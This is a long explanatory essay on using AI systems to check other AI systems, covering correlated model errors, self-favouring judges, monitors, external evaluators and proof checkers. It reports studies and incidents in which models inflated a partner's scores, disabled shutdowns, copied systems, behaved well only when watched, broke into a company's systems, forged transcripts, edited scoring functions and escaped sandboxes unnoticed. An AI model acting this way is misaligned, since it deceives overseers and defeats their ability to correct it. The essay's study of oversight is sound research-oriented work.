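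Elasky and colleagues suggest testing a critic and a judge before relying on them, to see whether the critic is better at spotting errors and whether the judge checks what it is told. Like the hotel owner's secret orders to her cleaner, the test needs cases whose answers are known, so a principal can run it only on work that she, or someone she trusts, can still check.

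## Experiments on whether AI checkers are independent

An AI system that checks another may make the same mistakes because both have learned the same wrong rule. It may also favour work that resembles its own, or notice a fault and choose not to report it in order to protect the other system.

### How often models make the same mistakes

When a checker agrees with the system it checks, usually nobody looks further, so mistakes that both make go unnoticed. How often two models agree doesn't measure how often they share mistakes, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and make mistakes independently, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

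In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) built a measure of model similarity that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models from a public leaderboard, comparing each model with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

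*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four possible answers to each question, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

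Random picking is a lenient standard, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of more accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different developers and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

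A judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, and to reject a right answer to a question it gets wrong. As a result, judges in the leaderboard data overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A weaker model used to check a stronger one is therefore likely to reject some good work as well as miss some errors.

### When both checkers accept a false claim

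Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied two checkers that judge the same claims separately. Suppose the first wrongly accepts a share $p_1$ of all false claims and the second a share $p_2$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if they err independently. The share of false claims that both accept is then

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

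The first term is the overlap that chance would produce. The second is the extra overlap that comes from failing on the same claims.

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims (10% of 5%). If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, multiplying that by the standard deviations of the two checkers' errors (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218) adds about 2 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5%. The total can't exceed 5%, because the better checker accepts only 5% of false claims on its own.

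| Correlation between errors | False claims both accept | Better checker's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% |

A moderate correlation therefore removes nearly half the benefit of the second checker. The formula also shows how much accuracy a principal can give up in exchange for independence. If she replaced the 5% checker with one that accepted 8% of false claims but had a correlation of only 0.2 with the first, the two would jointly accept 2.4%, about the same as before.

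Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 models from five families, using five collections of true and false claims. They took each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones from the model's internal activity. After they adjusted the two methods to accept equally many claims, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims according to their answers and 9.1% according to one type of probe. The probes did better because they were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

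People often recommend choosing a checker from a different family of models. With the same type of probe, this lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

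According to the formula, the benefit was so small because correlation accounted for only about half of the shared false acceptances. The rest came from each model's own error rate. Individual pairs varied far more than families did, from 0.5% to 29%, so a principal learns much more by measuring the pair itself than by checking that its models have different makers.

The comparison between model families used probes rather than written answers. The claims were short and fixed, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning. They suspect that errors may overlap more when one model checks another's work.

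### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring whether two models err independently normally requires an answer key, which a principal who needs checkers probably doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, each has contradicted itself and they certainly share an error. The principal can detect this without knowing which claim is true.

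She cannot detect the cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be. On three of the collections, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models accepted were false, but contradictions proved only that at least 2% to 11% were. A model trained to answer consistently would contradict itself even less often, without necessarily being right more often.

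The principal can also look for shared errors where the models are least sure. When the researchers ranked jointly accepted claims by the confidence of the less confident probe, 23% of the most doubtful tenth were false, compared with 10% of all such claims. This ranking required no answer key for the claims under review, though training the probes required one for other claims. A more accurate probe was better at finding shared errors, and examining two models' internal activity together was no better than examining the better model's alone.

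### Nine judges with two votes

If a second checker adds little, a principal might try a panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which Gorbett and colleagues cite, Kohli (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Together, the nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, and calculated the number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, it is

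$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are statistically equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Nine judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%, although a principal without an answer key would not know which member was best. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

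Human readers disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so some of these shared "mistakes" may be reasonable interpretations. But this doesn't explain most of the result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a different test with clearer answers. Human opinions overlap too, but Kohli roughly estimates that ten people provided four to six votes' worth of information, about twice as much as the models.

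Choosing one judge from each company lowered the figure to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard cases. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Better ways of pooling the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

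Correlations between pairs can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found that on open-ended mathematics, programming and science questions this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise figures implied. When every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can help. When the same science questions were multiple-choice, there were hardly any that every model got wrong, perhaps partly because some model will usually guess right. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make a panel look safer than it would be on real work.

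### Leniency towards its own work

Companies often have an AI model review work it has just done, for instance by asking a coding assistant whether its own change to a program is safe. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in this position. Each model rated the same piece of work twice, once in a new conversation where it was presented as a user's submission, and once in a conversation where it appeared as the model's own earlier contribution.

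The models tended to rate work as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own, though not every model did so on every task. In one programming test, a model rated a working solution above a faulty one 99% of the time when it judged them in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it wrote and rated each solution in the same reply. Its ratings rose most for faulty solutions. In another test, the models were five times as likely to approve insecure code they had written after following malicious instructions hidden in a project's files.

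Some individual ratings reversed completely. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave its own leak of confidential documents a risk score of 0 out of 10, though it had rated the same action 9 or 10 in a new conversation. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more time to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

The bias was usually much weaker when the work came from another model, even if the conversation presented it as the judge's own. A developer who tests a reviewer on old examples may therefore conclude that it is reliable, and then use it on work the reviewer has just produced, where it is unreliable. The test that Elasky and colleagues recommend for critics and judges would also miss this problem unless it included such work.

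Khullar and colleagues do not think the models were scheming. But they point out that the consequences resemble collusion, since a monitor is more lenient towards work it recognises as its own, even without a bribe. The tests were simple, however, and the researchers could say little about how strong the bias would be over a long piece of real work.

A judge may also favour other models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). This need not be favouritism, because a judge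 that makes the same mistakes as another model will mark them as correct.

### Protecting another system from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) examined how AI models behave when doing their task properly would lead to another AI system's shutdown. The study put eight models in simulated companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). Each model had to evaluate another AI system or manage the computer files that contained it. Nobody told the model to prevent the shutdown, but it could learn from company records or its own memory how well the two had worked together.

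All eight models sometimes protected the other system. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown process, behaved properly only when they expected monitoring, or copied the system to another computer. The published summary gives a maximum rate of 99%, but typical rates were far lower. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports figures from an earlier version of the study with seven models. In that version, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner to safety in up to 97%.

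Other models did much less. Dietrich (2026) reports in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* that GPT-5.2 misreported scores and interfered with shutdowns at moderate rates but never copied a system. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and argue that its partner deserved an appeal. Dietrich considers this safer than secret sabotage because the people in charge learn of the objection and can still act. Rates were also much lower, though not zero, when the record showed that the other system had been uncooperative.

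The presence of another system also made most models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1% of trials when alone and in 31% with a partner. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, which reports a separate experiment with four models, found a similar rise for GPT-4o, from 1% to 43%. Of the four models, some overrode the shutdown, some refused on principle and some complied fully.

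*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, covered the main tests on five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, in which models gave more protection to more cooperative partners. The sizes of the effects were less stable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash, the most striking in the original study, differed by more than 20. These figures are also the least certain, because Potter and colleagues could not reproduce them when they reran the model with their own unchanged setup. Google may have altered the model in the meantime.

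The replication also replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would be fired after a bad review. Four models protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI system. This counts against the idea that AI systems are especially loyal to one another. The protection seems to come more from reluctance to harm a colleague than from an alliance against people, but a principal would still get a false report.

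Nobody knows the cause for certain. The computer scientist Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team did not understand it. Possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of stories in the training data, and safety training that taught too broad an idea of harm. Kahn also describes Google DeepMind research that found earlier demonstrations of self-preservation depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Song says her team's prompts contained no such language, but the scenarios were still artificial, and the models may have treated them as fiction.

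The replication describes an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had set up an unauthorised message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another. This shows that AI agents can cooperate against their instructions outside the laboratory, though the account does not mention a checker covering up for the system it was checking.

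The models often revealed what they were doing in their written reasoning. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved in the replication, its reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. A second monitor that read this reasoning could have caught many of these cases if it had been willing to report them.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The bias that Khullar and colleagues found, which comes from the model seeing the work as its own earlier turn, has the most reliable remedy. A developer can copy the work into a new conversation and ask for a rating there. This uses somewhat more computing power than a follow-up question because the model has to read the material again. It does not prevent mistakes that the model would make in any conversation.

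Hiding who did the work is less dependable. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to 200 medical questions, with and without the names of the models that wrote them. The judges favoured their own answers either way. The bias was about 8% weaker when they could see the names, so they were probably responding to style, formatting or ways of reasoning.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed style as a cue by having ten models assess sets of story requirements that models had picked from a common list. Without labels, the judges no longer favoured their own selections. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Khullar and colleagues had found that such labels made little difference to ratings of computer code. Hiding labels may therefore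 help on some tasks, but in ordinary writing the style can still reveal the author.

A principal could try to disguise the style too. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced judges' preference for their own answers. But when they removed most of the differences in style, the preference came back. They suggest that a model can recognise its own work at several levels, including meaning, and a disguise that changed the meaning would defeat the purpose of the check.

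Dietrich proposes hiding AI systems' identities from each other to prevent them from protecting one another. He is developing a system in which three models assess a political statement and a supervising model combines their assessments. The supervisor currently sees which model wrote each assessment, and he would remove the names. He expects that short assessments written for a fixed role would reveal little about which model wrote them, but he has not tested this. The replication gives some reason to doubt that hiding names would work, since models also protected human colleagues. The record of past cooperation seems to matter more than the partner's name, so withholding that record might work better, although some models protected even uncooperative partners.

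Other proposals draw on how people fight corruption. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests rotating AI overseers, much as agencies rotate their inspectors to stop them from adopting the views of the industry they regulate. It also suggests separating the people who develop an AI agent from those who audit it, so that a team rewarded for the agent's performance does not decide what counts as misconduct.

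Idowu and colleagues did not test either proposal on AI checkers. The nearest evidence they cite comes from simulated markets, where penalties reduced price-fixing between learning programs, and a wider variety of models reduced it between AI agents. The researcher Eric Drexler has also proposed variety as one of the conditions for preventing AI systems from colluding. Rotation might well make checkers less likely to protect those they have worked with for a long time. It would do less about shared mistakes, because a replacement often has the same blind spots. Separate auditors would have less reason to overlook a fault, but they could still miss it if they relied on the same models as the developers.

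To share fewer mistakes, checkers probably need to work in different ways, not just come from different makers. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation, from 0.39 to 0.20, would increase the effective number of votes from a panel of nine judges from 2.2 to 3.5. He leaves open whether models with unusual designs, models trained as specialists, or panels that include people would achieve this.

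## How AI is checked in practice

In late 2026, AI models review what other models write and do, outside evaluators interview AI companies' staff, and small fixed programs verify mathematical proofs. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) call it "inescapable" that some models will have to oversee others. The claim that only AI can check AI goes further, because it leaves no useful role for people or simpler machines.

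### What models check inside the laboratories

OpenAI uses models to grade ChatGPT conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that searched past conversations for users who were growing upset, then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. In one conversation, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its centre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake, and when the user objected, it insisted there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in conversations where the user's mood worsened.

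Sheahan also had the judges rate the severity of each problem from 0 to 7, and compared their ratings with those of human experts. GPT-5 came closer to the experts than the older model o3 did, and o3 came closer than o1. Sheahan expects this kind of checking to improve as models do. But the test uses the experts' ratings as the standard, so it cannot show whether a judge has become better than the experts.

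OpenAI monitors its internal agents with four automated layers, according to the account it published in October. Activation probes, which read a model's internal activity, come first. The reviewing model and the investigative agent come next, followed by a further automated investigation.

The staff who respond have formal authority over every case, but the automated layers largely determine which cases they see. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic and tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The simulated attacks can include only misbehaviour that the testers have thought of.

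A monitor also has to be running, and OpenAI's was not when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's judgement that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in the system as it stood that month. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

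Some safeguards do not require anyone to judge the agent's work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, and safeguards that block certain actions. People also make some of the larger decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This could give people a clear point at which to stop the run, provided that they understand the documentation and have the authority to act on it.

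### Too much for people to read

The best argument for AI checkers is the amount of material to check. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) notes that one Anthropic investigation of security incidents involved 481 million transcripts of AI activity. A person reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 4,000 years to read them all.

People can find common problems without reading every transcript. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining the inside of AI models, tested three leading open models on three benchmarks and found cheating in 50% to 96% of the runs. Someone who understood the tasks and read a few dozen random transcripts would almost certainly have noticed it. But if a model did something dangerous once in 100,000 runs, a person who read 1,000 random transcripts would have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

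Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts in which people had already labelled the misbehaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assembled the collection. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a program for a coding contest but instead edited the scoring function so that it would pass any answer. All the auditors caught this. When Hall and Thompson set the auditors to flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all such cheating and about 80% of the cases in which a model hid its abilities.

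Those rates are less useful when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that models hide their abilities in 1,000 of a million transcripts. The auditor would flag 800 of these, along with 49,950 in which they don't, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need about two years to review them all, and the auditor would have missed the other 200 cases.

The same auditor could estimate quite well how common the problem is. If $f$ is the share of transcripts it flags, the true share $p$ is

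$$p = \frac{f - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05}.$$

If the auditor flags 8% of transcripts, about 4% contain the misbehaviour. This correction depends on knowing the auditor's error rates, which in this test came from human labels. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for measuring average rates, but not yet good enough for tasks that require catching nearly every case. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the auditing with the standard instructions.

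### Less evidence for any checker

According to the UK government's AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one advanced AI agent typically monitors another by reviewing the other's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. The institute's tests suggest that this reasoning is becoming less dependable for monitoring.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the earlier models the institute tested was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

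In another test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

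OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing anything down, and reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had warned in *Loss of Oversight*, based on 25 interviews with experts, that current methods would probably erode unless developers intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties monitors depend on were weakening faster than they had expected.

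A more intelligent checker does not solve this problem, because it cannot read reasoning that the model never wrote down. Probes might help, since they measure a model's internal activity. Using simple code examples, researchers at Goodfire found a direction associated with cheating by subtracting one average pattern of internal activity from another. Probes for this signal caught some cheating that AI reviewers of the written reasoning had missed. Such a probe performs a small calculation and is hardly an AI system, so it has no motive to protect the model. But someone has to supply its training examples, and AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace written reasoning.

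### Evaluators from outside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff much the same access to its internal systems as its own employees have. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because some of that information would help malicious users or competitors. So it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive details. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

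In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

METR's first large report on Anthropic after the October announcement shows how much redaction matters. METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, and included about fifteen staff interviews and a review of internal data. METR's staff concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024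 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they cannot assume the worst about it, as Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical buyer would, because a company with nothing to hide would also protect its commercial secrets.

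The access revealed something that no outsider could have found, and noticing it took some arithmetic but no unusual intelligence. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public statement in August, that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", with a private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

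METR is an unusual counter-agent because the company it examines invited it in. A company that chooses its own evaluator and decides what it can see could weaken the evaluation. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the assessment, though it used Anthropic's AI for free, mostly to analyse data. It can inform the public but cannot stop a training run. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

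These human evaluators also rely heavily on AI. For its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and a message board with about 1.2 million pieces of files. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and had to ask OpenAI several times for more capacity. METR called its AI helpers "often-unreliable" and found that one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often accepted the point of view of the agent it was examining. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have protected it if the helpers had been deceiving it.

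The agents under investigation had also tried to alter the evidence. According to Henry, METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out having missed better ones. METR needed AI to read more than a small part of the material, but people decided what to look for and how much to trust the answers, and they chose to publish their doubts about their own tools.

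### Proofs that a small program can check

A proof checker is a small, fixed program that verifies each step of a formal proof. It lets people rely on a proof that no person found and that may be too long for anyone to read. Its method is easiest to see in a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. The first number is even, so it equals $2m$ for some whole number $m$.
2. The second is even, so it equals $2n$ for some whole number $n$.
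3. Their sum is therefore $2m + 2n$.
4. This equals $2(m+n)$, because $xy + xz = x(y+z)$ for any numbers.
5. The sum is twice a whole number, so it is even.

The program checks the fourth line by comparing it with the general rule. They match if $x$ is 2, $y$ is $m$ and $z$ is $n$. This check doesn't depend on the line's purpose or where the proof is going. Finding a proof is much harder. If a mathematician had ten plausible choices at each of 100 steps, there would be $10^{100}$ possible sequences, but a checker has to verify only the 100 steps of the one that worked.

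In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large table. The proofs show that calculating the permanent takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a widely used proof checker.

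No rival AI has to look for mistakes in a proof written in Lean, and it doesn't matter whether the model that wrote it was honest. Strulovici's chain of monitors would stop escalating at a monitor who could not take a bribe, and a proof checker comes close to being one. The part of Lean that everyone has to trust is short enough for experts to examine, and programmers have written independent checkers for the same language. Lean can also list the assumptions behind a proof, which exposes a model that has assumed what it was supposed to prove.

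People still have to check the definitions, because a proof checker would accept a valid proof that used a faulty definition of VNP, even though it proved a different theorem. The definitions here are far shorter than the proof, and specialists have worked with them for decades, so people can check them without being able to find the proof.

With software, it is harder to say exactly what needs proving. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists of names, and defines success as producing a list in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this definition. The company would also have to require that the new list contain the same names as the old one, and a checker cannot detect that this condition is missing.

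In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a joint project with the company Theorem. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), an earlier project to verify the core of a single operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof, so the work improved the software as well as checking it.

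The proven properties are narrow. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs, running one task at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This rules out a serious class of faults in those programs, but it doesn't show that the library does what its users want or that it is safe when several tasks run at once.

Most decisions that people delegate have no such specification. Nobody could write one for the voting advice that JPMorgan's Proxy IQ gives, or for judging whether an AI agent's plan is in its company's interest. Sometimes an exact rule can cover part of a decision, such as a rule that forbids an agent to send files outside the company's network. A fixed program can enforce that rule, but someone still has to judge what the agent does within it.

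### What happens to human skill

People need skill to write a specification, interview an engineer or decide whether an alarm is real. A study of Polish doctors raised the concern that regular use of AI may weaken such skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during examinations of the bowel. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 such examinations. The study measured how often they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

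| Period | AI in use during the examination? | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

After AI arrived, doctors working without it found adenomas in 6 fewer patients out of every 100. They may have come to rely on the system to direct their attention. But this was an observational study, and the table shows that the doctors did worse in the later period even with AI than they had earlier without it, which suggests that something else had also changed. They were also doing nearly twice as many examinations, so they may have been more tired or hurried.

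Go players had the opposite experience. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a program stronger than any human to estimate how good each move was. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, but it rose noticeably after the program AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these were better than earlier novelties. Some of the improvement may come from memorising the programs' openings.

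In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people could learn ideas that only a program had discovered. They searched the internal activity of the chess program AlphaZero for patterns that were rare in human games and that another program could learn. They gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas. The grandmasters first chose their own moves, then studied AlphaZero's, then tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often than before. With so few players, ordinary practice could account for part of the gain.

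The way people use the AI probably explains much of the difference. A Go professional studies with a program and then plays without it, so she has to learn the skill herself, and the result of each game shows her whether she has improved. The Polish doctors had the system running while they worked, and a doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't find out right away.

The results in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) fit this explanation. Developers who learned a new programming library with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later test, compared with 67% for those who learned without one. Among those with the assistant, developers who asked for explanations tended to do much better than those who had it write the code. The researchers did not assign people to these approaches, so those who asked for explanations may have learned more simply because they were more curious.

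Companies could therefore ask reviewers to reach their own verdict before they see the AI's, as the grandmasters did, and to do some of their work without it. This would slow them down, and better players are still no match for the best programs. But in Go, people have learned to exploit a weakness that a counter-agent found. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program played so badly overall that amateurs could beat it, but it found that KataGo often failed to detect when an opponent was slowly encircling a large group of its stones. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

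## Arguments about AI far more capable than people

Kellin Pelrine could beat KataGo because another program had found a weakness simple enough for a person to learn. KataGo was also superhuman only at Go. No experiment has tested whether people could use one AI to check another if both far outclassed every human judge at persuasion, planning and technical work. Researchers who disagree about this have had to argue from analogies, game theory and what they know about how developers train AI.

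### An eight-year-old hiring adults

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky (2022) uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. People who must decide which highly capable AI systems to trust are like an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no adult she can trust. She has to hire someone to run the company, invest her money and decide where she will live. Some applicants want to help her, some will flatter her, and some plan to rob her. She can set them a trial task, but she can't read their CVs or check their references.

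Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, hopes the child could get the candidates to criticise one another, so she would only need to verify basic facts. He calls the equivalent for AI "checks and balances".

This can work even if the candidates are dishonest. Suppose an AI with a hidden aim finds a security flaw in a company's computers. It might say nothing until it could exploit the flaw. But a developer could train several AIs purely to find and patch flaws, and let each score well only if it found some that the others had missed. An AI that kept quiet would then do badly, and it could not be confident that the others would keep quiet too. Karnofsky would similarly train auditors by rewarding them for compelling arguments that an answer people liked was misleading.

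Karnofsky describes two ways the plan could fail. The AIs might coordinate, since an auditor with aims of its own could do better by not warning people about the worst problems. Their dispute might also become too hard for people to judge. If one adult tells the child that another is deceiving her, and the other denies it, she may have no way to work out who is right. Karnofsky considers this "genuinely uncertain". He suggests making coordination harder by using AIs that differ from one another, including weaker ones that are less dangerous because of their limits. A powerful system would then have to deceive all of them as well as the people.

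He also fears that the method could work for years and then fail without any visible sign, once AIs could coordinate extremely well or reason with concepts that people could not learn. A long record of success would then be weak evidence that the method still worked. In 2022 he had little sympathy for anyone who was confident that the chance of an AI takeover was below 10% or above 90%.

*Response to Holden's alignment plan* objects that Karnofsky's tools are too similar to the tools people have used to build institutions, few of which have reduced the risks to humanity's survival. Institutions have a better record at the narrower job of restraining one powerful agent. For example, the English Parliament sent most of General Monck's soldiers home, but Monck was no more intelligent than the members of Parliament.

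### Making collusion difficult

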